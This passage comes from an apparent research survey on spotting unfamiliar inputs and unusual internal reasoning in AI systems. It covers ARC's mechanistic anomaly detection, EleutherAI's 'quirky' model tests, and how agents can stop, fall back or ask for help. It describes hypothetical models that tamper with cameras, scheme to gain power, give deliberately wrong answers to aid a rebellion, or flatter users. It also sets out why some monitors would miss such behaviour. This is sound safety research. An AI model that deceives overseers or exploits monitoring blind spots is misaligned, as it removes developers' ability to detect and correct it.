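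Across three sets of reasoning questions and two models, Liu and colleagues' two scores had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78, compared with 0.62 to 0.73 for perplexity. Here perplexity was calculated with the model that produced the answer, whereas MOOD uses a separate model trained on safe conversations. The boundary score added less than one millisecond per token. Liu and colleagues say the advantage can shrink when answers are only a few words long.

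Some researchers argue that OOD detection and hallucination detection both measure a model's uncertainty. Li and colleagues would object that being unsure between known options isn't the same as encountering something new. Correctness and safety are also different targets. Accurate instructions for making a weapon are not a hallucination, and an assistant that lies about a failed tool call may have little uncertainty about its wording. Hallucination detection therefore can't replace a monitor for unsafe behaviour, though it could help detect failures that come from guessing.

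OpenAI has tried looking for unforeseen failures without defining a familiar region or giving its models a list of failures to look for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how the company's reasoning models search past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, for signs that the user's mood got worse. The models then assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong and group similar cases.

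In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete some data, and the assistant supplied code that deleted entire rows. The request was ambiguous, and the mistake became clear only when the user reported losing all their data. A monitor that read the conversation before the user ran the code would have had much less evidence of the mistake. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Without the underlying rates, it is hard to estimate how many conversations the models must read to find one violation.

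More capable models were better at this work. On a test set that mixed real conversations with deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, GPT-5 found more of the problems than the older o3 and o1, with a better balance between missed problems and false alarms. Its estimates of each problem's severity were also closer to those of human experts.

The search starts from the user's reaction, so it will tend to miss failures that users enjoy or never discover. Extreme sycophancy may improve a user's mood, and a user who doesn't know that the assistant emailed their data has no reason to be upset. Sheahan reports that the models found some problems that users seemed not to have noticed, but only in conversations that had already attracted attention for another reason. In one, the assistant had helped write a message that looked like a romance scam. The search found it because the user's draft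 happened to mention being in distress.

The method also works only after the harm has happened. It can give developers examples of a failure they hadn't thought of, which they can add to a guard model's training data. This works well for mistakes like the Excel macro, which are likely to recur and do limited damage each time, but it can't prevent the first instance of a failure that does irreversible harm.

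## Detecting unusual internal reasons for an output

To catch a harmful failure the first time it happens, a developer might look for a change inside the model. The Mahalanobis score in MOOD uses internal activations, but it measures only how far they are from the usual ones. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* is the task of flagging outputs that a model produces for different reasons than those that explain its behaviour on trusted data.

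Unusual inputs and unusual reasons don't always occur together. The cat-dog classifier may never have encountered a dog in a wetsuit, but if it recognises the dog by its muzzle and ears, as it does other dogs, its reasons are normal. A language model may receive a routine request to tidy up some code and first work out whether anyone will check the result. If it never did that on the trusted data, its reasons are unusual.

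### A diamond and its cameras

Paul Christiano set out the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on aligning AI systems. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

In his example, several cameras film a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts very accurately what they will show over the next hour. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will still be there, but the model predicts only images, and the same images can arise in different ways. The diamond may stay where it is, or a thief may replace it with a fake or tamper with the cameras.

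The predicted images follow a very specific pattern in which millions of pixels form a diamond, the cameras agree from different angles, and the diamond looks the same from one frame to the next. One explanation is that developers trained the model to match reality, where diamonds stay put. But training also explains why the model correctly predicts the images from a tampered camera. Christiano wants a *mechanistic explanation*, which traces how the model computes the pattern from its weights and inputs.

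Suppose the explanation for the diamond appearing on camera is that the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same but the explanation no longer applies. It would fail even for an atom-for-atom replica. A diamond normally keeps its shape because small disturbances can't rearrange its atoms, whereas the swap is a huge disturbance that happens to leave the same arrangement in place. If a thief somehow kept the diamond on camera for the normal reason, Christiano thinks one could plausibly say that they hadn't stolen it.

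### How much the normal reasons explain

The general version of the problem uses a function *f* that runs the model on an input *x* and returns a number describing the output, such as how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe. On the trusted data *D*, this number varies around an average E[*f*]. For a new input *x\**, the task is to determine how much of the deviation

*f*(*x\**) − E[*f*]

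comes from the normal reasons, meaning those that explain the variation on *D*.

For an invented example, suppose the vault has ten cameras and *f* is the number of them that the model predicts will show the diamond. On *D*, fog sometimes blocks a few cameras, and the average is 8. For a new input, the model predicts that all ten will show the diamond, a deviation of 2. If the air is clear, the normal reason accounts for all of it. But if the fog is thick enough to leave only five cameras with a view, the normal reason accounts for a deviation of −3, and something else must have added 5:

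2 = −3 + 5.

Here the normal reason is known and the contributions are additive. With a large neural network, a developer would first have to explain the model's behaviour on *D*, which requires a definition of "explanation" and a way to find explanations in the network. The developer could then test whether the explanation still applies to *x\**.

### Heuristic arguments

ARC is looking for *heuristic arguments*, which are weaker than proofs, because it doesn't expect anyone to prove that a complex network's weights make diamonds persist. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity by presuming that its parts are independent unless someone points out a connection. Unlike a proof, it can be overturned by a further argument.

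Suppose a network multiplies two internal values, *X* and *Y*, whose averages on *D* are 2 and 3. With no known connection between them, the estimate for the average product is 6. If someone then notices that both values rise when the diamond is in view, and that this gives them a covariance of 1.5, the estimate becomes

E[*XY*] = E[*X*] E[*Y*] + Cov(*X*, *Y*) = 6 + 1.5 = 7.5.

The explanation for the size of the product now includes the connection through the diamond. If the product is large on a new input even though no diamond is in view, that part of the explanation doesn't apply.

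Real networks have billions of weights, so a developer would need an algorithm to find such arguments. Christiano called this step quite difficult and thought there was a good chance it was impossible, by ARC's plan or any other. He had some ideas, such as learning features and using them to work backwards through the model, but he knew of cases where they failed.

He had a more definite proposal for the test. Suppose that on *D* the diamond appears safe because nobody touches it (95% of cases), because a guard stops a thief (4.5%) or because someone tampers with the cameras (0.5%). The developer doesn't know which of these reasons are bad, but is confident that bad ones account for less than a share *ε* of the cases, say 1%. Any set of reasons that covers at least 99% of cases could then be the full set of good ones. For a new input, the developer looks for the set that explains it least:

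*explained*(*x\**) = min over plausible sets *R* of the share of the effect on *x\** that *R* explains.

If tampering produced the new image, the developer can leave tampering out of the set and still cover 99.5% of *D*. That set is plausible but explains none of the image, so the detector raises an alarm. Leaving out the guard would reduce coverage to 95.5%, which is too low, so every plausible set includes the guard and a successful defence raises no alarm. If *ε* were 5%, a set without the guard would be plausible, and a successful defence would also raise an alarm.

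The test also depends on what counts as a separate reason. If "the guard stops a thief on this particular Tuesday" counted, its share would be so small that the developer could always leave it out, and every input would raise an alarm.

In 2022, ARC had a working idea of what an explanation is, but no final definition and no general method for finding explanations. It had proposed a test and was still trying to make it work in a special case. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher who has criticised the plan in detail, says nobody has anything close to a working algorithm for detecting anomalies from a set of trusted examples.

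### Why it might reveal deception

Christiano hopes the same method will help with deceptive alignment, where a model's inputs may give no sign that its behaviour is about to change. He imagines a model that predicts videos but has the goal of maximising the number of paperclips. In training, it calculates that it must predict accurately to survive. Once deployed, it calculates that some deliberately wrong answers would help a robot rebellion and lead to more paperclips.

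Both behaviours use the same parts of the model, but the answers vary for different reasons. In training, they vary because the model's beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to report those beliefs honestly stays fixed. In use, they vary with what would help the rebellion, so the model's beliefs about the videos would no longer explain them, even if the videos looked ordinary.

After an alarm, the developer could shut the system down and retrain it on the flagged case. Christiano accepts that this may not be enough if even a temporary shutdown would be catastrophic, or if nobody can work out the right answer.

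### Harmless novelty and constant motives

Matolcsi doubts that the method could separate dangerous changes from harmless ones. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to grab the diamond. The AI guarding it builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's, and the diamond falls back into place before leaving the vault. If *D* contains no nanobots, it is hard to see why this defence should count as "the usual reason" when tampering with the cameras doesn't. The detector might raise a false alarm, as MOOD's detectors did on Swahili.

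Christiano had already conceded that if nobody tries to steal the diamond in *D*, a clever defence may look as abnormal as tampering. He thought this might be acceptable when the aim is to catch deception, because people could inspect the flagged cases. Whether it is acceptable depends on how many cases are flagged. Matolcsi suspects that a slightly different type of drill would cause a false alarm, while others at ARC expected it would take something much stranger. He adds that the disagreement may not be meaningful without an algorithm to argue about.

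He also thinks that a scheming model may act for the same reason throughout. It behaves well in training because this helps it gain power in the long term, and it later betrays its developers because that also helps it gain power. If "it does whatever serves its power" explains its good behaviour, the betrayal is not an anomaly. The delivery robot that learned to look for doors is a simpler example. It hands over a parcel at an empty doorstep for the same reason it handed over parcels in training, so even a perfect test for unusual reasons would not flag it.

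A defender of the method can answer that the desire for power never varied in training, so it explains none of the variation on *D*. The model's beliefs explain that variation, but stop doing so when it starts to lie. This answer is good if the model was always honest in training, but Matolcsi points out that it may already have carried out small, unnoticed acts of subversion. Strategic answers would then be part of the normal explanation, and the threshold *ε* would exclude them only if they were rare enough.

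ARC sometimes studies an easier case, *safe distillation*, where what counts as an anomaly is undisputed. A slow model *T* is trustworthy, and a faster model *U* solves the same tasks but may be scheming. An anomaly is any case where *U* does something that *T* would not. The detector has to detect these cases without taking the time to run *T*.

Matolcsi is pessimistic even here. Suppose *U* is a strong chess program and *T* is an exhaustive search through all possible continuations. They often choose the same move, but he can't imagine how anyone would match *U*'s activations with steps of *T*'s search to explain why they agree, or to notice when *U* plays badly on purpose.

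### The fragility of tampering

ARC's proposed answer to harmless novelty uses more than one sensor. In 2022 Christiano suggested adding a pressure plate under the diamond. On a quiet night or after a clever defence, the camera and the plate both read as they do because the diamond is safe, whereas tampering produces the readings in some other way.

A later version, which Matolcsi describes, uses the fact that half-finished tampering tends to give an incoherent picture. The developer asks a powerful predictor what the cameras would show if the AI carried out only some of its planned actions:

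| The AI's plan | With all actions | With some actions deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the door and call a guard | Both cameras show the diamond | Both show the diamond, or both show an empty vault |
| Steal the diamond and fake both camera feeds | Both cameras show the diamond | One may show the diamond while the other shows an empty vault |

If carrying out some subset of the plan's actions makes the cameras disagree, the plan probably involves tampering. The nanobot defence would pass this test, because leaving out half of it might let the robber escape with the diamond but wouldn't make the cameras disagree.

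Matolcsi calls this a clever idea and expects it to be useful in some cases, but he has several doubts. The number of possible selections grows exponentially with the number of actions, so a plan with 30 actions has about a billion. He thinks an efficient search could probably deal with this. He is more concerned that an AI could hire people to tamper with the cameras. If the developer deletes half of the hiring steps, those people may not turn up, and the cameras will all show the same thing.

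ARC might respond by deleting parts of the explanation instead of physical actions. The explanation would include two separate facts, that the hired people will tamper with one camera and that they will tamper with the other, and deleting either would make the picture incoherent. But an honest defence also depends on facts such as gravity staying constant, and Matolcsi has no idea what the predictor would show if someone deleted that fact. He says he may have misunderstood this part of the proposal.

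The test can also wrongly flag an honest AI. Suppose a robber tries to steal the diamond and fake the camera feeds, and the AI protects the diamond and every camera. If half of the AI's actions are removed, the robber gets control of half of the cameras and the feeds no longer match, so the AI's plan looks like tampering. Matolcsi says ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution yet.

He also sees little connection between the proposal and heuristic arguments. A developer could delete or alter parts of a plan, or add noise to a model's activations, without any theory of explanation. He considers such experiments very promising but independent of the rest of ARC's programme.

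### Experiments with quirky models

Researchers can test simpler versions of mechanistic anomaly detection without waiting for a theory of explanation. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, fine-tuned language models to be "quirky". The models answered as accurately as they could when a prompt contained the name Alice, but followed an unreliable rule when it contained the name Bob. That rule sometimes gave the right answer, so researchers couldn't always tell from the answer alone which method a model had used.

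The detectors learned only from Alice's answers to easy questions and then had to separate Alice's answers from Bob's on hard ones. In the first experiments, published in December 2023, a simple method had an average AUROC of 0.95. But a detector could have succeeded just by distinguishing the two names. EleutherAI therefore introduced 16 names that behaved like Alice and 16 that behaved like Bob. The detectors learned from four of the Alice-like names and were tested on the other twelve and on twelve Bob-like names. This made detection much harder on several of the question sets.

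EleutherAI compared detectors that use activations with more mechanistic ones that estimate which parts of the model an answer depends on. The mechanistic detectors use *attribution patching*. For each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, they estimate how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if someone replaced the head's output with its average:

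estimated effect = gradient × (average output − actual output).

The gradient is the rate at which the preference changes with the head's output. If the gradient is 0.5, and the head's output is 3 but its average is 1, replacing the actual output with the average would lower the preference by about 1. The detector then flags an answer whose list of effects is unlike the lists for the trusted answers.

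Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, report these average AUROCs for two open models of similar size, one from Mistral and one from Meta:

| Features | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Estimated effects | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
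| Estimated effects | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |

The local outlier factor compares the density of trusted examples around an input with the density around its neighbours. The mechanistic detectors were slightly ahead on Mistral and behind on Llama. In EleutherAI's earlier report on Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance on activations averaged 0.871 instead of 0.816 and did better than every mechanistic detector. With either figure, the mechanistic approach had no consistent benefit, and combining the two kinds of features didn't clearly help.

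In an encouraging result from the earlier report, the Mahalanobis detector did about as well on questions where Alice and Bob would give the same answer (0.866) as on questions where they would differ (0.856). It could therefore detect a difference in processing that didn't show in the output, as a detector would have to do with the diamond. But fine-tuning had taught the model which names go with Bob's rule, so the detector may have picked up the model's recognition of such a name rather than the faulty reasoning that followed.

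The results also varied widely between tasks. Johnston and colleagues found averages across all detectors between 0.86 and 0.97 for both models on addition, subtraction, multiplication and squaring. On questions about city populations, the average was 0.909 for Mistral but 0.494 for Llama, which is no better than chance. On judging a text's sentiment, the average was close to chance for both models.

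Harmless novelty may have caused some of the failures. In one set of science questions, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so even Alice's test answers were unlike the trusted ones. The average AUROC for Mistral on this set was only 0.524. But the detectors still worked on Mistral for the population questions, which had a similar imbalance.

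### Why Llama was harder

On three of the question sets, Llama never properly learned to behave differently for Bob, so a detector had nothing to find. This can't explain the failures on population and sentiment, where it did learn to. In a follow-up, EleutherAI found that Llama was less confident than Mistral on the non-arithmetic questions and leaned more towards the correct answer when answering as Bob. More importantly, its activations for Alice and Bob were closer together. EleutherAI measured this with

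separation = ‖*μ*_Alice − *μ*_Bob‖² / total variance,

where *μ*_Alice and *μ*_Bob are the average activations for each kind of name. If the averages are 1 unit apart and the variances of all the features add up to 100, the separation is 0.01. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well below about 0.01 and that few did badly above 0.1.

This explains the scores, but not why Llama's two ways of answering look so similar inside the model. The finding is also unsurprising, since a distance-based detector needs some distance between the groups. A developer couldn't use the measure to predict whether a detector will work, because calculating it requires examples of the abnormal behaviour.

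More elaborate descriptions of the activations made little difference. One detector used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites activations as a small number of active features, and counted the features that had never been active on trusted data. Its results across question sets and layers had a correlation of 0.99 with those of the ordinary Mahalanobis detector, so the two mostly succeeded and failed in the same cases.

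The detectors improved when they could also learn from the unlabelled test questions. The best one then averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. This approach suits a developer who can collect many suspicious cases and search them for a pattern. But Bob has only one unusual way of answering each kind of question, and EleutherAI notes that many examples may not help if every anomaly is of a new type. The approach would also be too late to prevent the first anomaly.

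EleutherAI called the results discouraging and lowered the work's priority. Llama was still clearly quirky on some tasks where the detectors failed, which suggests that a model can develop abnormal behaviour that matters in practice without these methods detecting it. The results are weaker evidence about ARC's plan, because the detectors checked only whether activations or estimated effects were statistically unusual, and none contained an explanation of what produces Alice's answers.

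### ARC's programme in late 2026

ARC now focuses on the missing explanations. It measures progress by whether a method that reads a network's weights can predict the network's average output more accurately than running the network on random inputs, with the same amount of computation. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes the conjecture behind this measure, that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, some mechanistic algorithm can estimate it at least as well (the *matching sampling principle*).

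Sampling can easily miss rare disasters, such as a chatbot giving one dangerous answer in a million conversations. A method that works from the model's weights can be used without first observing such an event.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports the main success so far. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network in which each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies a fixed function to each sum. The paper uses ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights are random, as they are before training.

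Calculating a neuron's average output can be more accurate than estimating it from samples. If the neuron's input comes from N(0, 1), its average output after ReLU is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging 100 random samples would typically give an error of about 0.06. The next layer adds up many such outputs with random weights. These sums are again roughly normal, so one can repeat the calculation. ARC's method, *cumulant propagation*, also tracks the most important ways the values depart from independent normal distributions.

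For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than 1% of the arithmetic operations. It often took longer to run, though, because ARC hadn't optimised it for real hardware. With about as much computation as *N* samples would need, it also sometimes estimated rare-event probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/*N* with an error below 30%.

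A random network has learned nothing, so its outputs have no reasons worth inspecting. In a trained network, particular complicated dependencies between neurons can matter a great deal, but the current method doesn't track them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to start with an explanation of the random network and update it a little with every training step, but it has no algorithm for this. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of tiny trained networks, includes one with only 432 parameters, for which ARC would consider even matching random sampling a major breakthrough.

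The method also breaks down as random networks get deeper. In June 2026 ARC opened a public contest for better methods, with at least $100,000 in prizes (ARC, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). Entrants may use any method, including sampling. The current phase uses networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep and closes on 17 October 2026 (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*).

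In the discussion of Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026), a reply on ARC's behalf suggests that a developer could use a good explanation, without first deciding which reasons are normal, to estimate the probability that something would look "horribly wrong" if people investigated an incident. That probability should jump when a model starts trying to take over, whatever its motive. This would avoid Matolcsi's problem of constant motives, but it wouldn't catch a takeover that left nothing for investigators to notice. The reply acknowledges that ARC would then have to return to the causes behind what people observe, as in the diamond example.

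Christiano thinks good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but he puts the chance that finding them is practical at less than 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

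## What an agent can do when it may be outside its training

Even a complete explanation of a model's reasons would only produce an alarm, and the system would still have to respond. Responding is hardest for an *agent*, a system that takes many actions in a row, because each action changes what the agent meets afterwards, and an alarm that comes one step too late may be useless. Many agents learn by *reinforcement learning*, in which they try actions, receive a numerical reward, and gradually adjust their *policy*, the rule that selects the next action.

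### A coin in the wrong place

In CoinRun, the video game from the earlier example of goal misgeneralization, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training. By the end of training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the agent collects the coin about 95% of the time, according to Plaut. If someone moves the coin, the agent jumps over it on its way to the right-hand wall, because nothing in its training distinguished getting the coin from reaching the wall.

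Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether such an agent could avoid the mistake by asking for help. They trained another agent on levels with moved coins to act as a supervisor. Whenever the original agent's OOD score passed a threshold, the supervisor chose the next action before the original agent resumed. The agent scored 10 points for reaching the coin in a level and nothing otherwise. The researchers tested each method on 1,000 levels and compared methods that asked for help equally often.

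Five of the scores used the agent's output, such as the probability of its most likely action. All five did better than no help, with no significant difference between them. But the agent usually asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it came to the coin. Moving the coin had little effect on the agent's overall confidence. When the threshold was set so that the agent would have asked on 20% of steps in training, it also asked on about 20% of steps in the new levels.

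The researchers also tried Deep SVDD, which trains a network to place familiar inputs near a central point and scores a new input by its distance from that point. It barely outperformed the output scores when applied to the raw images, but did clearly better when applied to the agent's internal features. Neither version beat an agent that ignored the game and asked for help at every step with a fixed probability. This random asking clearly outperformed the output scores and roughly matched Deep SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random asking helped because it spread requests over the whole level, so the supervisor could steer the agent towards the coin before the agent passed it.

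To see how much room for improvement there was, they trained two more systems on the test levels, which a real developer couldn't do. These systems learned when to hand control to the supervisor, and both did far better than any detector. The one that received the images handed over control on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received only the agent's internal features did so on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. It had learned to hand over control near ledges, where the coin often lay.

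Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin. Running to the right earned the full reward in training, so tracking the coin would not have increased it. The evidence is indirect, because the system that learned from these features might have missed information they contained. But if the conclusion is right, no detector built on this agent's features or outputs could react to the coin, just as Li and colleagues' small classifier could not tell dogs from cats.

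### Why random asking is hard to beat

Plaut describes a follow-up by Pavel Czempin and colleagues, which was still under submission when he wrote. It changed one rule, so that the supervisor plays the rest of the level after the agent first asks for help. Two simple methods did best. One asks for help when the highest action probability falls below a threshold, and the other, as before, decides at random at every step whether to ask. Deep SVDD and an ensemble did no better than choosing at random, at the start of each level, whether the supervisor should play it.

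Asking at random on every step may sound equivalent to drawing lots, but it favours levels that are going badly. If the agent asks with probability *q* at each step, the chance that it has asked by step *t* is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*t*.

With a *q* of 0.002, this is 18% for a level that lasts 100 steps and 86% for one that lasts 1,000. The agent has no timer, but the rule has much the same effect as asking for help when a level takes too long. Plaut compares it to a person thinking that they have worked on a task for a while without solving it, so it is probably time to ask.

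The rule works in CoinRun because standing at the wrong wall does no harm. If the wall killed the agent, the level would usually end before the agent asked for help. Plaut suggests testing this version of the game next, since the worrying cases are those where reaching the wrong goal causes harm.

The change of rule probably also explains why asking for help when confidence is low did well in the follow-up, after doing worse than asking at random in the original study. In the original, an agent that asked at the wall got one good action and then returned to its old behavior. In the follow-up, the supervisor keeps control and can go back for the coin. Even so, Plaut describes all the methods as moderately successful at best. He thinks a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than those researchers usually test OOD detectors on.

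### Alarms that come too late

A robot's designers mainly want to know whether an alarm prevents damage, rather than whether help improves a score, as in CoinRun. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) studied this with a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and moves it to a target. In familiar conditions, the arm succeeded in 99 of 100 episodes and never dropped the box dangerously, which the paper defined as onto the floor or from more than 10 cm above the table.

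The arm was then tested under five changes that were absent from its training. The box was doubled in each dimension, made 20 times heavier, replaced with a sphere, placed near the edge of the table, or made to slide at a constant speed. Three detectors monitored each episode. One measured the distance to the nearest training states, one predicted several steps ahead, and one, called PEDM, learned how the arm and box normally respond to each action. On the usual test of separating changed from familiar conditions, their average AUROCs were between 0.89 and 0.90.

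It is hard to tell from such figures whether the alarm comes in time. The researchers therefore replayed every episode that ended in a dangerous drop and found the last step at which the arm could have prevented the drop by not moving. On average, that step came 10 to 20 steps before the drop, depending on the change. The table shows the results for PEDM, with 100 episodes for each change. The last two columns convert the published rates into numbers of episodes.

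| Change | AUROC | Dangerous drops | Preventable by standing still | Flagged in time | Other episodes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigger box | 0.99 | 52 | 51 | 51 | 47 of 48 |
| Heavier box | 0.78 | 30 | 30 | 13 | 39 of 70 |
| Sphere | 0.98 | 36 | 32 | 29 | 63 of 64 |
| Box near edge | 0.77 | 12 | 11 | 9 | 46 of 88 |
| Moving box | 0.98 | 68 | 27 | 20 | 32 of 32 |
| Total | | 198 | 151 | 122 | 227 of 302 |

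PEDM separated the bigger box and the moving box from familiar conditions almost equally well, but it gave a timely warning for 51 of 52 drops with one and 20 of 68 with the other. The heavier box looks normal until the arm tries to lift it, so the first evidence of a problem may come when little time is left.

The detector was also poor at telling dangerous novelty from harmless novelty. It flagged about 75% of the episodes in which no dangerous drop occurred, and Haider and colleagues accordingly describe OOD detection as overly sensitive and not very specific. Stopping the arm at the start of a randomly chosen 75% of these episodes might have prevented about 113 drops, not far below PEDM's 122. A detector's advantage over random stopping is that it should mostly leave familiar episodes alone.

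False alarms also occur in familiar episodes. The threshold allowed the detector to flag 1% of familiar time steps. If alarms were independent, a 50-step episode would have a 39% chance of containing at least one. In practice they probably cluster, so fewer episodes would be affected, but a developer has to measure false alarms per task as well as per step.

### Stopping

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop, but this works only if the world stays safe while the agent does nothing. With the moving box, standing still could have prevented only 27 of the 68 dangerous drops, presumably because the box kept moving while the arm did not.

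Stopping is also dangerous when the agent is halfway through a task. A surgical robot can't safely stop after the first incision, and a car that stops in the fast lane to avoid an accident may cause one. If a software agent cancels a customer's old flight and then quits because it is unsure about the new one, the customer is worse off than if the agent had never started. It is therefore safer to check for unfamiliar conditions before an action that is hard to undo.

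Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri and colleagues, including Plaut, tested quitting with language-model agents. They used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which the agent uses simulated tools, so its mistakes don't affect real people. Another language model rated the agent's safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3. Twelve models did all the tasks three times, once with the normal instructions, once with a sentence saying that they could quit at any time, and once with a detailed list of situations in which they must quit, such as being unable to rule out negative consequences or needing more information to act safely.

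The detailed list raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The single sentence raised safety by 0.17 and lowered helpfulness by 0.01. (Plaut writes that the detailed list reduced helpfulness less, which contradicts his table, but both losses are tiny.) The closed models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had the largest safety gains, averaging 0.64, though some of them also lost more helpfulness.

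An earlier study gave the researchers some reason to expect that models could judge when to quit. Plaut, Khanh and Trinh tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that models gave their chosen answer a higher probability when it was right. This held even for chat models, whose probabilities don't match how often they are correct. For example, a model that gives 90% to all its right answers and 80% to all its wrong ones is badly calibrated, but its probabilities still separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

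Quitting may not have caused the improvement in the quitting experiment, because the detailed instructions also tell the model to think about risk. Plaut plans to compare them with a safety reminder that doesn't mention quitting. The instructions concern risk and missing information, so the experiment gives little evidence of whether models recognise unfamiliar situations. Neither set of instructions tells the agent to leave things in order before it quits, and an average over 144 tasks could hide a few in which abandoning the job did more damage than finishing it would have.

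### Switching to a fallback policy

If stopping at once is unsafe, designers can prepare a safer fallback policy. A car can slow down and pull over, and a robot arm can lower a box to the table before letting go. Such a policy is usually simpler than the one it replaces, so engineers can test it more thoroughly.

Relying on a fallback assumes that it is safe in the situation that triggered the alarm, which tests under familiar conditions can't establish. Fog that confuses a car's camera may also hide the edge of the road, making it unsafe to pull over. Lowering a box works if the robot arm grips it firmly, but may not work if the object is actually a sphere. A fallback that uses different sensors from the main policy, or needs very little information, is less likely to fail at the same time.

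Some researchers build systems that design a fallback when one is needed. Hodge and colleagues describe one called FORTRESS, in which large pretrained models suggest goals for a robot in trouble and a planner finds a path to one of them. The system accepts a new fallback as safe if it isn't close to a known failure. This makes the response more flexible, but the robot again has to rely on known failures to judge an unfamiliar situation.

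An agent that switches to a fallback policy must also decide when to switch back. A drone that lands at the first alarm may be safe but useless. If it instead resumes its task as soon as the out-of-distribution score drops, it may alternate between two policies that were each tested only from their own starting positions.

### Asking a supervisor

Asking for help can resolve an ambiguity that the agent could never settle from its training data. For example, the agent can ask the owner whether the vase matters. But the supervisor has to be available, understand the situation, and answer in time. Plaut therefore wants the agent to do something safe while it waits, which relies on the same assumptions as stopping and fallback policies.

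Requests for help may also arrive together, because a distribution shift can easily affect every copy of a system at once. Suppose each delivery robot requests help once an hour on average, and each request takes a person two minutes. One supervisor could then handle at most 30 robots, and in practice fewer. If it snows and all 30 request help at once, the last one waits almost an hour. Average demand is therefore a poor guide to how many supervisors a company needs.

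Deferring to a supervisor can also generalize badly, because an agent that has learned to defer may not notice when the supervisor is wrong. In an experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent had to visit coloured places in a particular order. In training, a partner sometimes showed the correct order, and the agent learned to follow the partner. The researchers then gave it a partner that visited the places in the worst possible order. The agent kept following and did far worse than if it had moved at random, although it could observe the rewards it was getting.

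### Gathering information

An agent could also try to work out its intended goal by experiment instead of asking. *alignment can improve generalisation through more robustly*, a text from the forum LessWrong, applies this idea to CoinRun. The agent should start out roughly equally confident that its goal is the coin and that its goal is the wall. It should then look for an experiment that distinguishes the two, such as trying each, and update its beliefs until it is reasonably sure. The text argues that an agent able to do this is unlikely to suffer serious harm from misgeneralization, while one that can't do this can't do science and is therefore less dangerous.

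Trying each possible goal is a good approach in CoinRun, where a wrong guess wastes a few seconds. But the agent has to represent both the coin and the wall as possible goals, which the PPO agent apparently didn't. It also needs feedback on which goal was right, or it will learn nothing from trying them.

Learning by trying becomes dangerous when the experiment can't be undone. If an agent breaks a vase to find out whether it is valuable, any answer comes too late to help the owner. Plaut illustrates the problem with a choice he calls "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to a reward of 0, with no way back. An agent that can learn only by trying will end up in Hell in one of the two possible versions of the problem, however clever it is.

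An agent can often gather information in less drastic ways. A robot can look at a strange object from another angle, and a software agent can read a file before deleting it. These checks help if the information is available and there is time to find it, but the agent must already know which checks are harmless.

### Learning from a mentor without trying everything

An agent that hasn't acted yet can't tell the two versions of Heaven or Hell apart, so it needs information from somewhere else. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) let the agent ask a mentor questions in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. They proved a more general result in a later paper with Juan Liévano-Karim.

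The setting is a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. The agent doesn't know the environment in advance, some actions may be irreversible, and nobody resets the world after a mistake. At any step, the agent can ask the mentor, who demonstrates what to do in the current state. The agent's *regret* over *T* steps is

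regret(*T*) = E[mentor's total reward] − E[agent's total reward].

The theorem says that some algorithm guarantees

regret(*T*) / *T* → 0 and queries(*T*) / *T* → 0

as *T* grows. The agent's average performance approaches the mentor's while the share of steps on which it asks falls to zero. The number of questions may keep growing, only more slowly than the number of steps. If it grew like the square root of *T*, for example, the agent would ask 100 times in 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in a million, so the rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%.

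The result about regret implies that the chance of an early, permanent mistake shrinks towards zero as the planned number of steps, *T*, grows, though some chance may remain for any particular *T*. Suppose instead that, however large *T* was, the agent had a 1% chance of falling into Hell near the beginning while the mentor went to Heaven. The agent would then lose about 1 point per step with a probability of 1%, so its regret would be about 0.01*T*, and regret(*T*)/*T* would stay near 0.01 rather than approach zero.

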